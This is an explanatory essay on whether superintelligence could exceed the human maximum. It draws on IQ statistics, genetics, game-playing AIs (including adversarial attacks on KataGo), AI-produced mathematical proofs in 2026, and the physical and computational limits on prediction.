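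If only a thousand people had ever lived, they might have taken their best thinker for the limit of what minds can do. We could be making the same mistake with eight billion. The human maximum is roughly where we would expect it to be if it were set by the number of people rather than by a nearby limit on ability. This doesn't show that better minds are possible, because the calculation relies on an assumption no one can check, that the distribution of ability continues past the most able person.

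The bell curve is also partly a product of how psychologists score the tests. Test designers give an IQ test to a sample of people, rank them, and convert the ranks into scores with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means doing better than about 97.7% of people, and an IQ of 195 means being about one in eight billion. By the same rule, an IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, or one person in 10^784. No population could be that large, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so "IQ 1000" has no defined meaning.

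IQ scores don't measure amounts of intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100. One commenter on Overcoming Bias asks whether Einstein was 20% smarter than him, three times smarter or ten times smarter, and observes that any of these could be right on some scale. Claims about what a superintelligence could do are easier to assess when they use units that don't depend on ranking a population, such as the time it takes to prove a theorem.

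### Genetic estimates

Some researchers have tried to calculate how intelligent a biological human could be. In a 2014 paper on embryo selection, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much IQ would rise if parents could identify the embryo with the best genes for intelligence. They assumed that the predicted IQs of embryos from the same parents vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would then be expected to be 1.54 standard deviations, or 11.5 points, above average. The expected gain is 18.8 points for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand. Choosing the best of ten in each of ten generations might add as much as 130 points, though they expected diminishing returns.

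These figures assume much better genetic prediction than anyone had at the time. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the tests then available would raise a child's IQ by only about 2.5 points on average.

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued that a person with the favourable version of every relevant gene variant might be 100 standard deviations above average. To see where such a number comes from, suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and that each is like a fair coin toss with heads as the better version. An average person has 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is 50. A person with 10,000 heads is 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. No such person has ever lived, because the chance of getting heads on all 10,000 tosses is practically zero.

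Both estimates assume that effects are additive, so that each variant adds the same amount whatever other variants a person has. This fits the data on living people reasonably well, but they are all within a few standard deviations of the average, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. A variant that makes the brain slightly larger may help on its own, but thousands of such variants together could produce a head too large for the body to support.

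Breeding shows that selection can take a trait far beyond its original range. Broiler chickens from 2005 grew to more than four times the weight of a 1957 breed at the same age, though fast growth has brought leg and heart problems. Units of weight still make sense outside the old range, but Hsu himself doubted that IQ scores mean anything so far out. He was still confident that such a person would far exceed anyone who has ever lived. The coin calculation supports Bostrom's view that biological intelligence could exceed the human maximum, since no one has ever had all the better variants.

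### Chimpanzees and humans

The gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees is far larger than any gap between people. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have been to the Moon, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on human decisions. If a modest change in the brain produced this gap, another might produce a comparable one.

Yudkowsky once drew a line of intelligence with a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left, a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side further along, and a long empty stretch beyond them. Many readers thought Einstein belonged much further to the right. On Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon suggested that the two sides had different scales in mind. If the scale measures how much work it takes to design a mind, the two humans are close together, because evolution took far longer to get from ape to human than to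 produce the differences among people. If it measures what a mind can accomplish, their positions are much less obvious. For example, a scale that counted discoveries of general relativity would put the village idiot level with the chimpanzee, since both would score zero.

The step from ape to human is also a single data point, so we can't infer from it whether the next step would have a larger effect, a smaller one or none. And people chose this example because the result was spectacular, whereas elephants have brains about three times the size of ours and have not built a civilisation.

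Culture, which changes far faster than brains do, is a rival explanation. We differ from people 50,000 years ago mostly in the knowledge that people have since passed on and added to. In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave a set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others. If that difference explains our success, a small improvement in copying may have allowed knowledge to accumulate, and that knowledge may account for most of the rest of our success.

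DragonGod, a writer on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is evidence about superintelligence, because the jump to general learning happens only once. A commenter replies by asking which part of this argument a chimpanzee could not have made about ants, shortly before humans took over the world. The question shows only that the chimpanzee would have been overconfident. We would expect a large gap whether such a jump happens only once or could happen again, so observing the gap gives a likelihood ratio near 1 between the two explanations.

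The culture explanation suggests that how well a machine's copies can pool what they learn may matter as much as how clever each copy is. Ability still matters, since chimpanzees also live in groups but have accumulated far less knowledge.

### Groups as superhuman minds

Organised groups already do what no individual could. An airliner contains millions of parts, and nobody knows how to make all of them. Some people on LessWrong therefore regard companies, governments and science itself as existing superintelligences. They don't qualify under the stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts, but groups are still the only minds we can observe that are superhuman across many different tasks.

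A group's advantage depends on how its members' contributions combine. If a job splits into separate pieces, as a search through a million chemicals does, a thousand people can finish it about a thousand times as fast as one. Estimates improve more slowly with group size. If a hundred people guess a weight and each is off by about 10 kg in a random direction, their average will be off by about 1 kg. But if they all tend to guess 5 kg too high, adding more people won't correct that.

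When a problem needs one good idea, a group may do no better than its best member, and the ability of the best member rises slowly with group size. The best of 100 people is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. The larger group also has about 50 million pairs of people who might need to talk to each other.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the moves against him, usually with a day for each move, after debating them in an online forum. Several strong young players suggested moves, and the 15-year-old Irina Krush organised much of the analysis. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and later said that he had never put so much effort into a game. The World team played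 far better than its average member could have, because thousands of people could explore different variations and share what they found, but voting could not give the team Kasparov's ability to judge a position.

The game is weak evidence because it is a single result, Kasparov could read his opponents' forum, and a better organised team might have beaten him. Still, it suggests that a mind much better than each member of a group can sometimes match the whole group, and that adding people is a poor substitute for adding ability.

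Medical research is a more important case, but harder to interpret. Thousands of scientists have worked on Alzheimer's disease for decades without finding a cure. It may be that no single person can hold enough of the biology in mind to see the answer, in which case a better mind could make a great difference. Or the answer may depend on slow experiments that nobody has done yet. Decades of failure are likely under either explanation, so they are weak evidence for choosing between them.

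## Tasks on which machines have passed the best humans

Machines have beaten the best humans at chess, Go and a growing number of other tasks. These results are the closest thing we have to direct evidence about superintelligence, though none of the machines is superintelligent.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, assume that there is "no human ceiling". By this they mean that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable human. They support the assumption with three claims:

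1. Machines have convincingly shown superhuman performance on several tasks.
2. AI systems are becoming more general, so the number of such tasks should keep growing.
3. No principled argument shows that progress would stop at the level of the best humans.

The assumption is weaker than it may sound, because a program that barely beat the world champion and then improved slightly every decade would satisfy it. The evidence for the claims varies in quality. Anyone can look up the results of a chess match, but the growth of the list is an extrapolation. Shah and colleagues say they looked for a principled argument against their assumption and found none, which they call "somewhat anecdotal" evidence.

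### The gap in chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove which player is stronger. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess play to 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating.

Chess ratings use the Elo system, which turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score:

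expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 50%, and a player who is 400 points ahead expects about 91%.

Shah and colleagues compare the best chess engine of 2024, rated 3643, with Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any human had reached. Under the Elo formula, this 761-point difference gives the engine an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−761/400)), or about 98.8%. Shah and colleagues call this a win rate, but the score also includes draws, each counted as half a win. Over 1,000 games, the engine could score 988 points by winning 988 and losing 12, or by winning 976 and drawing 24.

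The calculation also treats the two ratings as points on one scale, but the engine earned its rating against other engines and Carlsen earned his against people. Ratings predict results only among players connected by games, and adding 300 points to everyone on a list would change none of the predictions within it. If the engine list runs 300 points too high compared with the human one, the real difference is 461 points and the engine's expected score is 93.4%. If it runs 300 points too low, the expected score is 99.8%. The engine is much better than Carlsen either way, but we don't know the gap as precisely as 98.8% suggests.

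As players approach perfection, draws shrink the rating differences between them, so a very good player can be rated only slightly below a perfect one. Suppose a very good player faces a perfect one and avoids every losing mistake in nine games out of ten. If those nine games are drawn and the perfect player wins the tenth, the perfect player scores 55%, which corresponds to a rating difference of only 35 points.

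### Go, checkers and proteins

In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player. In October DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games, a lead of about 363 Elo points. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses this result to date superhuman play to 2017. By the Elo formula, the October version should have been Ke Jie's equal even if the May version would have won only 11% of a long series against him.

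In checkers, by contrast, the program Chinook reached the highest possible level without getting far past Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player in history, who already almost always drew. Tinsley defended his world title against Chinook in 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws, according to Rare Pike's *Checkers and Computers*. He scored 52.6%, a lead of about 18 Elo points. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta, which had built Chinook, proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Schaeffer said in Discover's *The next jump in artificial intelligence* that nobody alive could win another game against the full program, though somebody who played perfectly could draw.

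Even perfect play in checkers leaves room for improvement. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (Grace, 2020) explains that Schaeffer's team "weakly solved" the game, meaning they know how to guarantee a draw from the starting position. Another program might be better at luring weak opponents into mistakes.

Predicting a protein's shape is a scientific task with no opponent. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which laboratories can measure through slow and expensive experiments. In a blind contest in 2020, teams predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms.

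Shah and colleagues count AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein shapes more accurately than the most capable scientists. But its rivals in the contest also relied on software, and no scientist could work out the shape of a long protein chain unaided. Humans are also bad at arithmetic with large numbers, and mechanical calculators passed us at that in the 17th century. AlphaFold shows that beating humans by a wide margin can be very useful to science, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that people are good at.

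### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts and its researcher Katja Grace have estimated how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans.

| Task | Time to cross the human range | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years (1957–2006) | Still improving in 2020 |
| Go | More than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | Still improving in 2020 |
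| Checkers | About 38 years (about 1956 to 1994) | A guaranteed draw after 13 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | 3 years, from an untrained person to a trained one | Still improving in 2020 |

In the three board games, machines took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best. We might expect a shorter time if a village idiot and Einstein were almost side by side on the scale of intelligence, as in Yudkowsky's drawing. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found a much faster crossing for photographs, but it measured from the level of an untrained adult, who is already very good at recognising objects. These durations also depend on how hard people worked on each task and how fast their computers improved. For some tasks nobody can calculate a duration because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, researchers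 tested their programs only against experts.

Chess ratings also show no sign of a natural limit at the human maximum. A 1957 program was rated about 800, the best program of 2006 was rated 2902, and the best of July 2020 was rated 3558. Machines gained about 43 points a year before passing the best humans and about 47 points a year afterwards. AI Impacts could not find a good source for the 1957 rating, but if the true figure was 400, the earlier rate rises only to 51 points a year. A natural limit should have slowed progress as machines approached it, so the lack of a visible slowdown is strong evidence, for chess, of the "no human ceiling" assumption.

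### Gross errors in superhuman play

A machine can be better than every human on average and still make mistakes that no strong human would make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat them.

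In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The most effective attack lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo treated as safe even while its opponent was surrounding the ring. The attack was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

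KataGo beats the best humans, the attacking programs beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacking programs. Elo ratings cannot represent a circle like this, because each player's rating is a single number. Grace's inference about Ke Jie assumes that no such circle exists among him and the two versions of AlphaGo. That is reasonable when opponents are trying to play well, but it can fail when one is looking for a particular weakness in the other.

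Tseng and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), including training KataGo on the attack and changing its network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

Human champions may have similar weaknesses, but no one has been able to test this by playing millions of games against someone like Ke Jie without him learning from them. Still, if a superhuman player can make an error this basic in a game with simple rules, we shouldn't assume that a superintelligence would be reliable at everything it does better than us on average. Its errors would matter most where someone is trying to cause them, as in war or computer security.

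### Whether imitation sets a limit

Chess and Go programs can learn by playing against themselves, but language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote. One might therefore expect language models to level off at the ability of the people they imitate. This reasoning would be a principled argument of the kind Shah and colleagues looked for.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways around this limit:

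- **Noise.** A machine that gives people's average answer cancels out some of their errors, as a crowd guessing a weight does.
- **Specialisation.** People mostly write about what they know, so a machine can learn to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist.
- **Interpolation.** A machine can combine what two people know to answer a question that neither could answer alone.
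- **Priors.** A machine may start from assumptions that fit the world better than ours. If it learned to predict astronomers' records, it might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed.
- **Tacit knowledge.** People can often recognise a good summary or picture that they couldn't have made. A machine that learns their judgement can search for whatever they would rate most highly.

The first two are enough for a machine to beat the average person, and perhaps any single person across a wide range of questions. Cunningham also considers a much harder standard, beating whichever human does best on each question, which would require one of the other three. In 2023 he found little evidence that any machine had met this standard by imitation. Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model that learns from correct answers is not necessarily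 limited to the level of the people whose text it was trained on.

### Mathematics in 2026

The trend towards generality, Shah and colleagues' second claim, had produced little superhuman performance by 2025, when the superhuman machines were still those built for narrow tasks. Their main example of a general system was OpenAI's o1, which scored among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad. A year later, general-purpose models were solving problems that no mathematician had solved.

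An open problem meets even Cunningham's hardest standard, since no person has the answer. But companies tend to announce only their successes, so outsiders rarely know how many problems a machine tried. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoided this by fixing the list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

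OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released at once that month.

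The scores may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean is a separate task from finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

Three larger claims concern the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The table shows the status of each claim in late November 2026.

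| Result | Announced by | Checks so far | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down in finite time | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof; mathematicians are still studying the written version | The case without an external force |
| Yang–Mills theory in physics is mathematically consistent | OpenAI, 26 October | Lean proof; five outside physicists satisfied on 10 November | The other half of the problem, known as the mass gap |
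| The Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with the company's model Claude, 20 November | Several independent proof checkers | An explanation that people can follow |

The evidence is strongest for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof's 17 million lines of code. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which experts had already vetted. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it awards the prize.

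Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That kind of judgement was missing in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had in fact found solutions that people had already published.

The Navier–Stokes result needed checks of both its written proof and its Lean code. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the proof alongside a Lean version, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The solution also relies on an external force acting on the fluid, which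 the official problem allows, but mathematicians care more about the case without one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced what Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as a stronger result.

### Ability or effort

A machine might solve an open problem because it has better ideas than any human, or because it can easily put in more work than people ever did. A long-standing problem could be solved in either way, so we need details that would be more likely under one explanation than the other.

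Astra settled one of the Erdős conjectures in six attempts out of six and another in four out of four, and each success cost less than $300. If each attempt had only a 10% chance, the chance of eight more successes in a row after the first on each conjecture would be one in a hundred million, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The other four models each tried both conjectures once and failed every time. On these two conjectures, Astra was clearly more able than the other models. Most of the remaining conjectures stayed unsolved despite repeated attempts. Epoch ran 172 attempts on 56 of them, and all failed.

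Comparing Astra with mathematicians is harder because nobody knows how much work people had put into each problem. One of the five conjectures dates from 1931. Take a set of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it can be less than any given fraction of 2^n. Bloom thinks this may have been the oldest open Erdős problem, so people had probably tried to solve it.

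But people may have been trying to prove the wrong answer. Erdős expected the opposite answer to this problem, and also to the one that Astra settled in all six attempts, where the argument is elementary. A machine that can try to prove each possible answer for a few hundred dollars has an advantage over a mathematician who has to choose one to work on for a year. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to known methods that people happened to miss.

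Effort seems to explain more of the Yang–Mills result. OpenAI's proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s." Few people are as able as Balaban, so the proof is still a remarkable achievement for a machine, but it doesn't require an ability that no human has.

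To produce the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of its model for about 88 hours, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*. That is about 880,000 hours of running time, roughly the number of hours 440 people work in a year. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, guesses that having the copies work together contributed less than 10% to the success, and that the model's own ability mattered more. Nobody has tested this by giving the problem to a thousand copies, or to one copy for longer.

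The Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive case but also hard to interpret. Levent Alpöge directed Claude's work for about six weeks, so the proof shows what a mathematician and a machine can do together. He says in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Understanding AI also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a 900-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, for months. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's proof. If it is correct, the problem was not beyond the best humans.

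So far, no result clearly required an idea that people could not have had with enough time. The mass gap would be a better test, since Witten thinks there is no earlier work like Balaban's for a machine to build on. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a machine found one soon with modest computing, effort would be a much less convincing explanation for its success.

Even if effort explains most of these results, many useful problems may only need more work than anyone has been willing to pay for.

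### Where tests stop working

Many tests of AI lose their value near the human maximum because people wrote the answers. Suppose people labelled 1,000 photographs and got 50 wrong. A perfect machine would score 95%. A machine that had learned to copy the labellers' mistakes might score 98%, so the test would rank the worse machine higher. Cunningham argues that superhuman performance was so hard to find partly because tests depended on human labels. For some tasks, human opinion is the correct answer. If the meaning of a sentence is whatever most readers take it to be, no machine can understand it better than readers do.

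A test can also become too easy. Once several machines score close to 100%, it can't distinguish between them, and researchers call it saturated.

Tests that rate a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it have a similar problem. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in 50% of attempts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to pay skilled people to do them first. A task that no human can do has no human completion time, so the scale can't include it.

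Head-to-head games avoid this limit because machines can play each other, so chess engines' ratings could keep rising after 2006, when humans were no longer useful opponents. Open problems also avoid it, since a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. In other fields, researchers can compare a machine's performance with real-world results. They score AlphaFold's predictions against laboratory measurements, and they can use donations to measure persuasion and election results to measure political forecasting.

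These measures have their own weaknesses. Ratings depend on which opponents a machine plays, as the Go attacks showed. Open problems run out, and solving one doesn't show the limit of what the machine can solve. Published solutions may also enter later models' training data, and those models could then repeat them from memory.

### How the tasks got onto the list

We know about superhuman performance mainly from tasks where it is easy to produce and recognise. Board games have exact rules and a definite winner. Lean similarly checks mathematical proofs against exact rules. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, while cancer research and military strategy do not.

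This selection limits what we can infer. Suppose one person thinks machines can surpass humans at nearly every cognitive task, and another thinks they can do so only where the rules are clear and feedback is fast. Both would have expected machines to win at chess, Go and formal mathematics. Because these results are about equally likely under either view, a win at another board game should hardly change the odds between them. The same results are strong evidence against a third view, that the best human performance is a natural limit on every task.

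Protein structure prediction is a partial exception, because AlphaFold had no simple set of rules to apply. It got fast feedback in training, but only because laboratories had already spent several decades measuring the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from.

One superhuman result in a field with slow feedback and no such archive would help more in deciding between the two views than many more victories at games. It would also be harder to achieve, because feedback from something like a drug trial comes far more slowly than feedback from a game. The version of AlphaGo that won 89 games out of 100 had played 29 million games against itself in 40 days, or about eight every second.

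## How much room a task leaves for a better mind

Machines had very little room to improve on the best human players at checkers but a lot at chess, where the best engines may now be close to perfect play. To guess what a superintelligence could do at a task that no machine has mastered, we need to know how much room for improvement the task leaves, which depends on why people fall short at it.

### Removable and irreducible error

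Suppose a harbour master announces each evening how likely it is that storms will stop the next day's ferry. Tonight the chance is 30%, given everything anyone could know, but she says 50%. We can score her by squaring the difference between her forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the ferry stays in port and 0 if it sails. Lower scores are better, and her expected score is

expected squared error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

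where q is her forecast and p is the chance given the available information. The term (q − p)² is 0.04. It comes from her mistake, and better thinking would remove it. The term p(1 − p) is 0.21. This is irreducible uncertainty, and even a perfect reasoner who said 30% would expect to score 0.21. If nobody alive can do better than the harbour master, the headroom is 0.04, or 16% of her total error.

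Noughts and crosses has no headroom because people already play it perfectly. A fair lottery has none because all of the error is irreducible. A ticket with six numbers out of 49 has one chance in about 14 million of winning, whoever picks the numbers. (A clever player could still expect slightly more money by avoiding birthdays and other popular choices, because she would share the jackpot with fewer people.)

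How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on what information is available. If a buoy 300 km out to sea can show tonight whether a storm is coming, checking it moves the estimated chance that the ferry will be stopped from 30% to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. A better mind might think to check the buoy, or to put one there, and so reduce error that had looked irreducible.

Nobody can observe p directly. If someone achieves a low score over many forecasts, the irreducible part can't be much larger than that score. But if nobody improves on it, improvement may be impossible, or people may not have found it yet. We know that noughts and crosses has no headroom because we can check every possible game, and that a lottery has none because we know how the draw works. For most other tasks, the claim that people are near the limit relies on nobody having done better so far.

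Whether extra accuracy soon stops mattering also depends on the task. An insurer that pays out $1 million when a building burns down gains up to $90,000 per policy if better information cuts the chance of a fire from 10% to 1%. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% gains at most another $9,000. But suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any of them fails. It has a 37% chance of success if each step is 99% reliable and a 90% chance if each is 99.9% reliable.

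### Limits that apply to every mind

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to a superintelligence. The right-hand column of this table adds what each limit leaves open.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals cannot travel faster than light | Brains are far from these limits |
| Real time | Organisms and economies change at their own pace | Choosing better experiments, or simulating them |
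| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Which useful things are possible to build |
| Ignorance | Every measurement has finite precision | Better instruments, and better choices of what to measure |
| Complexity | Some problems may need more computation than any computer could do | Typical cases and good approximations |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Many of the particular programs people care about |

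Genewein and colleagues admit that we can rarely use these limits to determine whether a superintelligence could achieve something specific, such as curing ageing. The limits therefore don't resolve most of the disagreement. A cure for ageing would not need signals faster than light. Whether one is possible depends on facts about biology, such as how many kinds of damage build up in the body and whether a treatment can reach them all.

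### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error of e stays within a tolerable error of E for

T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

Suppose a weather service measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees, errors double every day, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, so the forecast lasts five days. Instruments ten times as precise would add only 3.3 days, and instruments a thousand times as precise would add 10. To forecast 30 days ahead, the service would have to measure temperature to within about three billionths of a degree.

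More thinking doesn't help with this problem. As Raye argues in his blog essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, a superintelligence would need far better instruments, and quantum physics limits how good those can be. But the formula assumes a perfect model of the system. Where people's models are poor, a better mind could greatly improve the forecast before measurement error became the main obstacle.

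### Problems too large to search

A van making a round trip through 60 towns can visit them in about 7 × 10^79 orders, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest route quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For problems like this, faster computers may help little. If the work doubles with every extra town, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more towns in the same time.

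But these bounds usually describe the worst case. In 2006, mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter. A route 1% longer than the best one would also be good enough for a delivery company. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well with far less computing than the worst case would require.

Codes are an exception because their designers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. A superintelligence might be unable to break a good code by calculation, but it could still trick somebody into revealing the key.

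Some of the limits are only conjectures. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the work needed to solve a certain family of logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI systems produced in 2026. Even if one of them is correct, the puzzles could still take far too long to solve in practice.

### Experiments and physics

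A superintelligence would also have to wait for its experiments. Suppose a new drug takes one year of thinking and nine years of trials. A mind that did the thinking instantly would cut the total only from ten years to nine. Choosing better drugs to test would help more. If one candidate in ten works and a laboratory tests them one after another, it needs ten trials on average to find one that works, which takes 90 years. If half the candidates worked, it would need two trials on average, or 18 years.

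People disagree about how much a mind could learn without new experiments. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has argued that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Kaj Sotala replies in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a machine could get much of its feedback from existing records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing, and they study by trying to predict each move before they look at it. A machine could study recorded conversations in the same way, though Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments.

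Records also aren't enough to answer every question about causes, as Raye points out. If healthy people are more likely to take a vitamin, even a very clever analyst may not be able to tell from data on who takes it whether it works. To find out, somebody has to give the vitamin to some people and not to others.

The brain seems to be far from the limits that physics sets on computing. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. A common but very rough estimate is that the brain does 10^15 operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, a machine using the same power could in principle do about 7,000 times as much computing as the brain. Light travels about 450 km in the time a fast nerve signal takes to cross a brain, so a computer could be hundreds of kilometres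 wide before its parts took as long to communicate as the brain's do.

### How close people are to the limits of prediction

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because good decisions depend on good predictions and prediction has limits. When someone forecasts a series of numbers, errors in the measurements and the model eventually swamp the forecast, and beyond that point more computing doesn't help. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), by Sebastian Benthall, models a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule and concludes that there are important limits on how much such a reasoner could improve its predictions by modifying itself.

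Sotala (2017) accepts that these limits on prediction are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The biological constraints on human brains have nothing to do with how predictable the world is, so it would be a coincidence if they had left us close to those limits.

Forecasting provides some evidence that ordinary people's errors are not all due to irreducible uncertainty. Superforecasters had an average error of 0.25 in the first year of the tournament that identified them, while the other participants had 0.37. (On this scale, 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5.) So at least 0.12 of the other participants' error, about a third, was avoidable. Forecasters who worked in teams also did better than equally trained people who worked alone, by 0.05 to 0.10.

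By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' error had fallen to 0.07. Easier questions may explain part of the fall, but an error that low leaves little room for improvement on questions of that kind. Sotala expects machines to gain mainly by considering more factors at once. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can track thousands of variables.

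For events far in the future, Lawrence has the stronger case. An earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible, arguing that the 20th century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

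Forecasting probably leaves the most room for a better mind at intermediate time ranges. People can already predict that the government will still be in office tomorrow, and perhaps no mind could predict who will govern in 50 years. Between these extremes, a better mind could forecast further ahead than people can.

A mind that can act also doesn't have to predict everything in advance, so it can still steer well when chaos rules out a plan that foresees every event. A cyclist can't forecast every gust of wind on an hour's ride, but she only needs to react to each one as it comes. Sotala makes a similar point about expert game players, who can't plan a whole game from the first move but still beat novices by adapting better.

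### Weather forecasts

Weather is the best case for measuring the limits of prediction because forecasters can check their work every day. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the limit of about two weeks on useful forecasts to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The 1966 study found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later experiments with more detailed models put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

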